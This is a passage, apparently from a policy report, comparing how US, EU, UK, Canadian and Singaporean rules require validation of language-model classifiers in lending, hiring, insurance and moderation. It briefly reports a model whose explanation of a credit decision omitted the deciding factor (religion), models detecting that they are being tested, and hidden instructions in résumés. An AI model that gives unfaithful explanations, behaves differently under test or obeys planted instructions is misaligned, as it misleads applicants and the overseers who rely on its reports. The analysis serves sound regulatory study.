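The agencies say they made the exclusion because the technology is new and changing fast. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes this to mean that definitive guidance is impractical, but points out that banks must still deal with the risks. The American Banker column accepts part of the case for the exclusion, on the grounds that SR 11-7 suited models that give the same output for the same input, and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby, welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation.

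The column objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors generative AI and who challenges the results, and the bank will have to guess which answers are good enough. The column also argues that the agencies, as in 2011, have issued something they call guidance but that banks will experience as a requirement. The comparison with 2011 is less convincing, because this time the agencies have said explicitly that non-compliance won't lead to criticism.

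Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to legislate, whereas federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, takes a middle position and argues that examiners can check these systems with their existing tools, without new rules.

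The novelty argument is much stronger for agents than for classifiers. The column's most worrying examples involve networks of agents, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. A loan classifier only sorts applications, so outcome analysis works on it without new theory. The design review and the information expected from suppliers do need adapting, but the 2026 guidance already allows for difficulties with both. The agencies could have left out agents and open-ended text generation while keeping classifiers in.

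In April the three agencies said that "in the near future" they would publish a request for information from the industry on model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. CRA (2026), a consulting firm, still described the request as planned in July, and it does not seem to have been published by early December.

Meanwhile, supervisors have been questioning banks privately about AI. Examiners began to raise it in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters reporting from June. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, citing people familiar with the matter, that by October three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models. The questions they describe were about Chinese technology, AI agents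 in cyber defence, and whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank could answer all of these well and still not know whether its loan classifier refuses the right people.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, with a framework to help its examiners review how banks use AI. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for what federal law calls artificial intelligence, and was introduced by an executive order in autumn 2026. It doesn't mean machines that surpass humans. The OCC explains in a footnote that the term covers the same technologies, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". In another footnote, the OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

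The OCC's list of uses begins with credit decisions, followed by payments and fraud detection. The framework also largely settles which document covers generative systems, at least for the banks the OCC supervises. The April guidance applies to non-generative models, and the OCC describes the new framework as "more applicable to generative and agentic" ones. A prompted loan classifier that falls outside the April guidance is therefore covered by the new framework, even if its answers are short.

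The framework has 16 components, from privacy to internal audit, and examiners are to apply them in proportion to the consequences of failure more than to technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By the same reasoning, a small language model that refuses mortgages without human review would count as much riskier than a far more capable one that summarises meetings.

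The most detailed public summary of the framework's model risk component is *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the international law firm Morrison Foerster. According to the summary, some established principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for development, validation and monitoring. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the potential consequences, how fast the system changes, whether it gives the same output each time, and how far it relies on outside or continuously updated models.

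In practice, that means revalidating the model whenever its version changes, running the same applications through it repeatedly, and collecting more results from the bank's own loans when the supplier keeps its training data secret. The OCC doesn't prescribe these tests, but an examiner who took the four factors seriously would probably ask about all three.

Morrison Foerster also notes that monitoring may look at rare events that could cause serious harm as well as at average performance, so a steady approval rate would not be enough. According to the firm, the OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each output before the bank uses it, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If a model refuses applicants automatically and a manager reads a weekly report, the manager is at most on the loop, and doesn't meet either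 definition without the ability to stop or reverse those refusals.

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), nothing in the framework is enforceable, and banks don't have to use it to assess themselves. But a bank that knows what its examiners may ask will usually prepare answers, which is much how SR 11-7 became influential. Nearly all of the framework describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, so two examiners could reach different conclusions about the same untested classifier.

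The OCC also acted alone. It supervises national banks and federal savings associations, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC share supervision of state-chartered banks with the states.

### The states' guide

State examiners were the first to get their own guide. On 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state regulators, released an AI framework for examining state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the framework covers generative systems, which federal model guidance leaves out.

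*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. That percentage counts banks regardless of size, and the largest ones mostly have national charters. The guide also covers companies that aren't banks, which may matter more. Many mortgage and consumer lenders have no bank charter, so federal model guidance never applied to them, and a small online lender is at least as likely as a large bank to try an off-the-shelf language model.

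### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The legal duty most likely to cause trouble for a language-model classifier is the duty to explain credit denials, which is separate from model risk. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer must normally notify them within 30 days and either give the specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. The reasons must be the principal ones for that decision, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet internal standards isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

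The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give applicants the specific reasons for denying them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, told lenders in 2022 that using a complicated algorithm doesn't excuse them from this duty. In 2023 it added that they can't just tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it wasn't the actual one. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on those statements.

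With a scorecard, a lender can find its reasons for denying an applicant with simple arithmetic. One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past repayment | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Debt compared with income | 30 | 48 | 18 |
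| Time in current job | 25 | 28 | 3 |
| Savings | 40 | 34 | none |
| Total | 115 | 155 | |

The letter would list past repayment and debt as the main reasons. Anyone can check these reasons against the scorecard, and applicants know that reducing their debts will help.

A language model doesn't assign points that the lender could compare. The lender could prompt it to explain a decision, but the explanation can omit the factor that decided the case, as Claude Sonnet 4's did with applicants' religion. A letter based on such an explanation would be wrong, however specific and well written, and the lender would have no way of knowing.

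A better method is to imitate the table with SHAP, using applicants who were only just approved as the background. Comparing an applicant with this group answers their question better than comparing them with the average borrower. AlMarri and colleagues needed 440 calls per case. At that rate, a lender with 1,000 refusals a month would make 440,000 extra calls a month.

No attribution method can fully explain an unstable decision. If a model refuses an application but approves it when the lender runs it again, nothing in the file fully accounts for the refusal, and a letter that cites the applicant's debts is at best incomplete. Lenders can reduce the problem by sending borderline cases to an underwriter, who can give their own reasons, or by using the language model only to extract facts and letting a scorecard decide, in which case the table above still applies.

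### A validation requirement in Regulation B

Regulation B also contains something that the banking guidance lacks, a binding definition of a statistically sound credit scoring system. To qualify, a system must meet four conditions:

1. It is based on data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate applicants' creditworthiness.
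3. Its developer built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when it loses predictive power.

A lender may buy a system built on other lenders' data, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. A system that fails this test no longer qualifies. Under the regulation, every other way of evaluating applicants counts as "judgmental", a category written with human loan officers in mind.

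A general-purpose model with a prompt almost certainly fails the first condition, because nobody developed it from a sample of borrowers with known outcomes. Legally, it is therefore closer to a loan officer's judgment than to a scorecard, even if it returns a numerical score. A model that the lender has fine-tuned on its own past loans has a stronger case for being treated as a scorecard, provided the lender validates it and continues to revalidate it.

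In practice, this mainly affects how lenders may use an applicant's age. A statistically sound system may use age as a predictor as long as it doesn't count old age against the applicant. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness, such as whether income will continue after retirement. A lender that prompts a language model should therefore leave the date of birth out of the file. A graduation year or a pension reveals nearly as much, so the lender also needs to run paired tests that change those details.

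### Federal fair-lending rules after 2025

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. Regulators used to enforce it against both disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of such a characteristic, and disparate impact, the theory at issue in the Workday case.

Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcement based on it, and in July the OCC removed it from its fair-lending examinations. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B entirely.

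This changes which validation results have federal legal weight. A name-swap test checks for disparate treatment. Bowen and colleagues found that models recommended worse terms for otherwise identical Black applicants, and that result would be as serious for a lender now as before. Comparing approval rates among real applicants checks for disparate impact, such as the effect of marking down career breaks, and a federal examiner may no longer ask for that comparison.

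Lenders can't safely drop the comparison, though. The Fair Housing Act also applies to mortgages, and private plaintiffs can sue under it. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact. Some states also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged among other things that its automated underwriting put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The time limit for bringing a claim can also extend into a later administration, and a lender that kept no records of approval rates by group would find it hard to defend its present decisions then.

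### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other countries have moved towards including language models in their rules, and CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. The European Union, for example, regulates AI according to how it is used, and its AI Act covers the credit scoring of individuals.

| | Status | Does it cover a prompted loan classifier? |
|---|---|---|
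| UK, SS1/23 | In force since May 2024 | Yes, through a broad definition of a model |
| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Takes effect in May 2027 | Yes, through a definition that includes AI |
| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | Draft published in November 2025 | Yes, generative AI is named |

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, wrote SS1/23 for banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models. Its definition of a model resembles the American one, except that the output may be qualitative, so the word "reject" counts as output whether or not it is an estimate. Banks must have validators who are independent of the developers and can challenge both a model's design and its use. For models from outside suppliers, the bank must make sure the validation meets its own standards, check that the supplier's data and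 assumptions are relevant, and analyse outcomes from its own use. A bank can't fully meet these requirements for a general-purpose model whose training data are secret, but it can analyse the outcomes.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), goes further by including AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. It applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, so it will cover a language model that sorts insurance claims as well as one that sorts loans. The institution gives each model a risk rating, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. Reviewers independent of the developers assess a model before deployment, and monitoring continues until the institution retires it.

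The Monetary Authority of Singapore has drafted guidelines specifically for AI. They would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. It would also apply controls throughout each system's life, including data and fairness checks, testing before deployment, human oversight, and monitoring of later changes. Rating by reliance suits classifiers, because the same model deserves more testing when it rejects applicants automatically than when an underwriter uses it for a second opinion.

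These documents set expectations but leave the methods largely to the institution. None gives a minimum AUC or a maximum flip rate, and a supervisor would struggle to set one figure for both mortgages and credit cards. But they establish that a bank has to validate the system. An American bank might use the same language model to screen loans in New York and through a British subsidiary covered by SS1/23. It would need an independent validation in London, but in New York it could argue that the model guidance doesn't apply.

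## How rules on hiring, insurance and content moderation treat validation

Bank supervisors first ask whether a model works. Most American rules on hiring software first address whether it selects some groups less often than others, and an employer can comply with several of them even if nobody has checked whether the people the software selects do the job well.

### The Uniform Guidelines and federal hiring policy

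The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 are the closest thing to a validation rule for American hiring. They cover any measure an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision, including a score from a prompted language model. If a measure has an adverse impact, the employer must produce evidence that it relates to the job, and show that evidence to an agency or court if someone challenges the measure. If groups have similar selection rates, the employer doesn't have to show that the measure relates to the job, even if it predicts performance badly.

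Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that civil rights law already provides the right test for a résumé screener, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination. The EEOC's current leadership is moving away from this view. At the agency's request, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) reviewed the Guidelines and concluded on 9 June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

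According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the opinion would also presume that selection procedures are job-related and leave open to challenge only those with no plausible connection to the job. A résumé screener would nearly always pass, since comparing a résumé with a job advertisement is plausibly related to the job, so employers would rarely have to find out whether its scores predict anything. Former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has enforced Title VII's disparate impact provisions for years without finding a constitutional conflict, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

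Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposed rescission of the Guidelines to the White House. The agency's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The change would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, according to National Law Review. The federal personnel office's own removal of the Guidelines took effect on 31 July, but federal agencies must still select staff with job-related, professionally developed procedures, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

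Employers would still be liable for disparate impact if the Uniform Guidelines were rescinded, because Congress wrote that liability into Title VII in 1991. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates, and private plaintiffs could still sue, as those in the Workday case have. But employers would lose the main official account of what a good validity study contains.

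In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to end the reports in which larger employers count their staff by race, sex and type of job. These reports help the agency spot employers whose workforce differs sharply from that of similar firms, but nobody can calculate selection rates from them because they leave out applicants who weren't hired.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires an independent audit, within the past year, of any automated tool it covers that employers use for hiring or promotion in the city. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers tools derived from machine learning or artificial intelligence that produce a score, classification or recommendation, so it can apply to a language-model classifier.

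*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audit measures only disparate impact, and only by sex and by race or ethnicity. An auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool selects better candidates, or whether it disadvantages older or disabled ones. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

New York City's rules on hiring tools also specify how auditors compare groups. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, then divides each share by the largest one. This ratio can miss a large gap if the employer interviews only the top few candidates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same average, but the standard deviation is 10 points for men and 8 for women. About half of each group scores above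 the median, so the audit ratio is about 1. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 16.45 points above the average, about 50 men and 20 women get interviews, a ratio of 0.4.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Get an interview | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |

The published ratio would be a perfect 1.00, although men are two and a half times as likely to get an interview.

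An audit may also cover a different system from the one the employer uses. The rules allow an employer that has never used a tool to rely on an audit of other employers' data. That may be reasonable for ordinary software, but two employers that use the same language model with different prompts and thresholds have different configured systems.

*Null Compliance* reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The study could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because the law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the tool's output outweighs every other criterion or can overrule people's conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tool meets this test, so an outsider can't distinguish an employer that decided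 it was exempt from one that ignored the law.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches where the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the audits would still contain no evidence of the hiring tools' accuracy.

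### California, Illinois and Colorado

California's civil rights regulations have expressly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. A court deciding a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found, and how the employer responded, although the regulations don't require testing. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. An employer that wants its tests to count in its favor will normally have to disclose them, even though some lawyers responded to the Workday case by advising employers to keep bias tests confidential.

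Separate privacy rules in California come closer to requiring that a tool work. From January 2027, people can generally opt out of a business's use of technology to make significant decisions about them with little or no human involvement. A business can refuse the opt-out in hiring if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules don't specify how a business should show that a tool works. An employer with no performance data could offer paired tests of merit, which would be better evidence than a supplier's assurance.

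Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 and requires employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The law's definition of AI includes generative AI, so it covers language models. But the law doesn't require any testing, and an employer may not learn that its screener discriminates until an applicant complains.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone furthest, by requiring reasonable care and annual impact assessments. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a law that drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a pending legal challenge by xAI, Elon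 Musk's AI company, could delay it.

The new Colorado law covers technology that materially influences decisions about employment, lending or insurance, among other things. It names predictions, classifications, rankings and scores as outputs, so it describes a language-model classifier well. The legislature's own summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sets out these duties:

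- The developer gives its customer documentation of the tool's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and reports material updates.
- The organisation using the tool tells people about it, and within 30 days of an adverse outcome describes the part the tool played.
- The person affected can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review.

The summary mentions no test of accuracy or bias. A developer must disclose the limitations it knows about, but a developer that has done little testing may know of few. The duty to report updates is more useful, because a customer that hears of a new version can rerun its own tests. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he or she must first give the company 60 days to correct any violation that is still fixable.

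### Which uses the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act requires evidence of accuracy only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses.

| Use | Position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Loans | High-risk if the system assesses an individual's creditworthiness; not for company loans or for detecting financial fraud |
| Hiring | High-risk, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates |
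| Insurance | High-risk for assessing risk and setting prices in individuals' life and health cover; claims are not listed |
| Content moderation | Not listed |

The Act classifies a system by its purpose, whether it is a points table or a prompted language model. The uncertain cases are systems that only help a person decide. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks but not profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, economic situation or similar traits, as the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas explains. Scoring a résumé or a loan application fits that description.

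In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set out its reading of the high-risk class in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Under the draft, a high-risk system stays in that class even if a human is involved, according to Mondaq. Workday and UnitedHealth both point out that people make the final decision, but that argument would not exempt a European screening system from the duties on high-risk systems. One of the Commission's examples of a hiring system, from its AI Act help desk, checks applicants' backgrounds and rates them as low, medium or high risk. The Commission has promised a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software firm.

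DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as meaning that a supplier that markets its general-purpose model for recruitment may be unable to avoid high-risk status by excluding such uses in its terms of service. If the supplier has clearly and consistently excluded them, responsibility can pass to the customer. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the "provider", the party that must test and document it. An employer could therefore become the provider by writing a screening prompt for an ordinary chatbot. This is sensible, because the employer chose the prompt, the answer format and the threshold, but many small employers won't know that writing a prompt can have this effect.

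### What the AI Act asks for, and when

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. It sets no minimum figure, but the provider must state the system's accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, which prevents it from running the test first and then picking a pass mark the system has met.

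The robustness duty covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A classifier that changes its decision when a résumé changes format is arguably inconsistent, and a rewording test is the obvious way to check for this, though the duty doesn't mention flip rates. The article also covers attempts to manipulate a system's output, such as hidden instructions in a résumé.

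The documentation must include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, any potentially discriminatory effects, and signed and dated test reports. A bank's validator would recognise most of this. The harder requirement is that providers use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer can meet that standard for its own test résumés but not for the text on which a supplier trained the model.

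For hiring and credit, providers normally assess their own compliance, without an outside body. They must give organisations that use the system instructions that include its accuracy figures, and must show regulators the full file on request. Applicants don't see the test results. Before first using the system, lenders and life or health insurers must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. This assessment is separate from measuring the system's errors.

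None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

Systems already in use on that date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender that starts using a classifier in October 2027 and never changes its design may never have to meet the accuracy duty. But the supplier will probably retire the underlying model within a few years, and the lender will have to replace it. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new model version or a rewritten prompt counts as a significant change. Based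 on the evidence from version tests, either should count if it changes many decisions, but a lender that wants to keep the exemption has an incentive not to measure how many change.

The Omnibus also makes it easier for employers to compare outcomes between groups defined by race, health or other sensitive characteristics. European privacy law restricts the use of the data this requires. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the wider permission to use such data for detecting bias among the main changes. The permission now extends to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Name-swap tests on invented résumés need no sensitive data, but they can't replace a comparison of real applicants,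 so an employer has a good argument that it needs both. The permission does not require organisations other than providers of high-risk systems to test for bias.

### Insurance claims

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses omits insurance claims, so a language model that flags suspicious claims for a European insurer is instead covered by an August 2025 opinion from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that are neither banned nor high-risk. Under the opinion, insurers should match their controls to the risk, such as those for data quality, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They should also monitor performance with suitable metrics, including fairness metrics where relevant. The insurer does the testing, and the supervisor can ask for the results. An insurer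 whose model only sorts claims into queues could justify lighter testing than one whose model rejects them.

US states regulate insurance, and their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. About half the states had issued it by late 2025. The bulletin defines generative AI and covers claims and fraud detection as well as pricing. Under it, regulators expect insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI systems, and to validate, test and retest them for errors, bias and unfair discrimination. The bulletin covers both accuracy and the treatment of different groups, which few of the American hiring rules do, but leaves the choice of test to the insurer. Regulators can request the insurer's records during an investigation, but policyholders have no right to see them.

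The NAIC drafted an AI evaluation tool in 2025 so that regulators would have a common form instead of working out each time what to request. A group of states agreed to pilot it in 2026. The tool is a set of questionnaires on how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems carry high risk, and what data those systems use. An examiner could use the answers to decide which claims classifier to examine first, but would learn how many honest claims it wrongly flags only if the insurer had measured that.

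Colorado has a stricter law, passed in 2021, which prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through outside consumer data or algorithms that use it. The law's definition of insurance practices includes claims management. The detailed rules require insurers to have a governance programme that includes testing. They have covered life insurers since 2023 and car and health insurers since 2025. The rules may not cover a claims classifier that reads only the policyholder's own file, with no outside data.

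In 2023 Colorado also drafted an unusually specific test for racial gaps in life insurance approvals. Insurers rarely know applicants' race, so they would estimate it from surnames and addresses, then compare approval rates after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. If a gap was statistically significant and at least five percentage points, insurers would have to look for the variables responsible. The draft doesn't require them to test whether the model predicts deaths or claims, perhaps because they lose money when it predicts badly. That reason is weaker for models that decide claims, because an insurer can save money by wrongly refusing to pay.

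### Content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act is the only one of these laws that makes platforms publish error rates. Since February 2024, all but the smallest have had to publish a report at least once a year on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. This covers any automated means, including a prompted language model. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official language. An overall figure would not show whether a model that moderates English well does much worse in Estonian.

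The Act doesn't define accuracy, so one platform can count only successful appeals as errors while another rechecks a random sample. It also doesn't require a sample to include posts the classifier left up. Two platforms' figures are hard to compare unless both explain how they chose the posts and who decided the right answers.

Very large platforms must also assess the risks their services create for society, including risks from their moderation systems, and take measures to reduce them. Each year, an independent auditor paid by the platform checks whether it has met its obligations. The platform publishes the audit report and risk assessment, with confidential parts removed. An auditor can report that a platform followed its procedures without measuring how often its classifier is wrong, so the audit is most useful when the auditor measures this on a fresh sample of decisions.

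Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Act assessment of AI built into a very large platform starts from the platform's risk assessment, risk reduction and audit under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can still investigate breaches of the AI Act separately.

Britain relies more on its regulator. Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes describing which steps are enough. When it decides whether to recommend technology that searches for harmful content, it must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is. Ofcom is therefore the first to assess accuracy, but it does so for a type of technology, and good results for one configured system may not hold for another. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that some platforms should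 check the accuracy, effectiveness and bias of such tools themselves. Ofcom can demand information from a platform or require a report by an outside expert, but platforms have no general duty to publish error rates by language, as they do in the EU.

### Prescribed tests or general duties

The table shows where each regime stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Evidence required | Who tests | Who sees the results |
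|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | Rescission pending | Job-relatedness, if there is adverse impact | Employer | Agency or court |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Group selection rates | Independent auditor | Public, in summary |
| California civil rights rules | In force | None, but bias tests count in court | Employer, if it chooses | Agency or court |
| Illinois employment law | In force | None | Nobody | Nobody |
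| Colorado AI law | From January 2027 | Known limitations | No test required | Organisation using the tool |
| NAIC bulletin | Issued in about half the states | Errors and bias | Insurer | State regulator |
| Colorado insurance rules | In force for life, car and health | Unfair discrimination | Insurer | State regulator |
| EIOPA opinion | Issued 2025 | Accuracy and fairness, according to risk | Insurer | National supervisor |
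| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From December 2027 | Accuracy, robustness and bias | Provider | Customers and regulators |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Error rates; risks for very large platforms | Platform, plus auditor for very large ones | Public |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | Risk assessment | Platform | Ofcom |

All of these rules can apply to language-model classifiers. They differ in how much they leave to the regulated organisation, and people disagree about how much they should.

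One reason to prescribe tests is that an organisation left to choose its own will tend to choose one it passes. A company could test with a short, artificial prompt and truthfully report a small racial gap, even if the gap is much larger with realistic prompts like those Karvonen and Marks used. Prescribed tests also let applicants, customers and regulators compare systems, which they can't do with the accuracy figures that the Digital Services Act requires but doesn't define.

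Opponents of fixed tests argue that they go out of date or invite gaming, and New York's median rule supports this argument. The rule suits a tool that passes about half of applicants, but an employer that interviews only 5% can satisfy it with a badly skewed shortlist. Suppliers of language models can also train them on published test cases, deliberately or by accident, and the models can detect that they are being tested, as they did in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment.

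This objection applies more to fixed test cases and pass marks than to a fixed procedure. A rule could require an employer to test the system as configured, on a random sample of its own recent applications and at its real cutoff, and to repeat the test whenever the model changes. The cases would be new every time, so neither the employer nor the supplier could prepare for them. Such a rule would still be hard on small employers, who have too few applicants for a reliable result and might have to rely on constructed pairs.

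Cost is a major issue in the politics of these rules. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that Colorado's rewrite followed years of negotiation between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and others worried about the burden on business, and that many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid the state. The rewrite removed the general duty of care and the impact assessments, so the opposition went well beyond the choice of metric.

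The EU has chosen general duties and left the details to technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard will be presumed to comply, so many will treat the standard as the prescribed test. The Digital Omnibus added flexibility by replacing a compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. But general duties left companies unsure what would count as "appropriate" accuracy without the standards. The standards were late, and the EU postponed the duties by 16 months.
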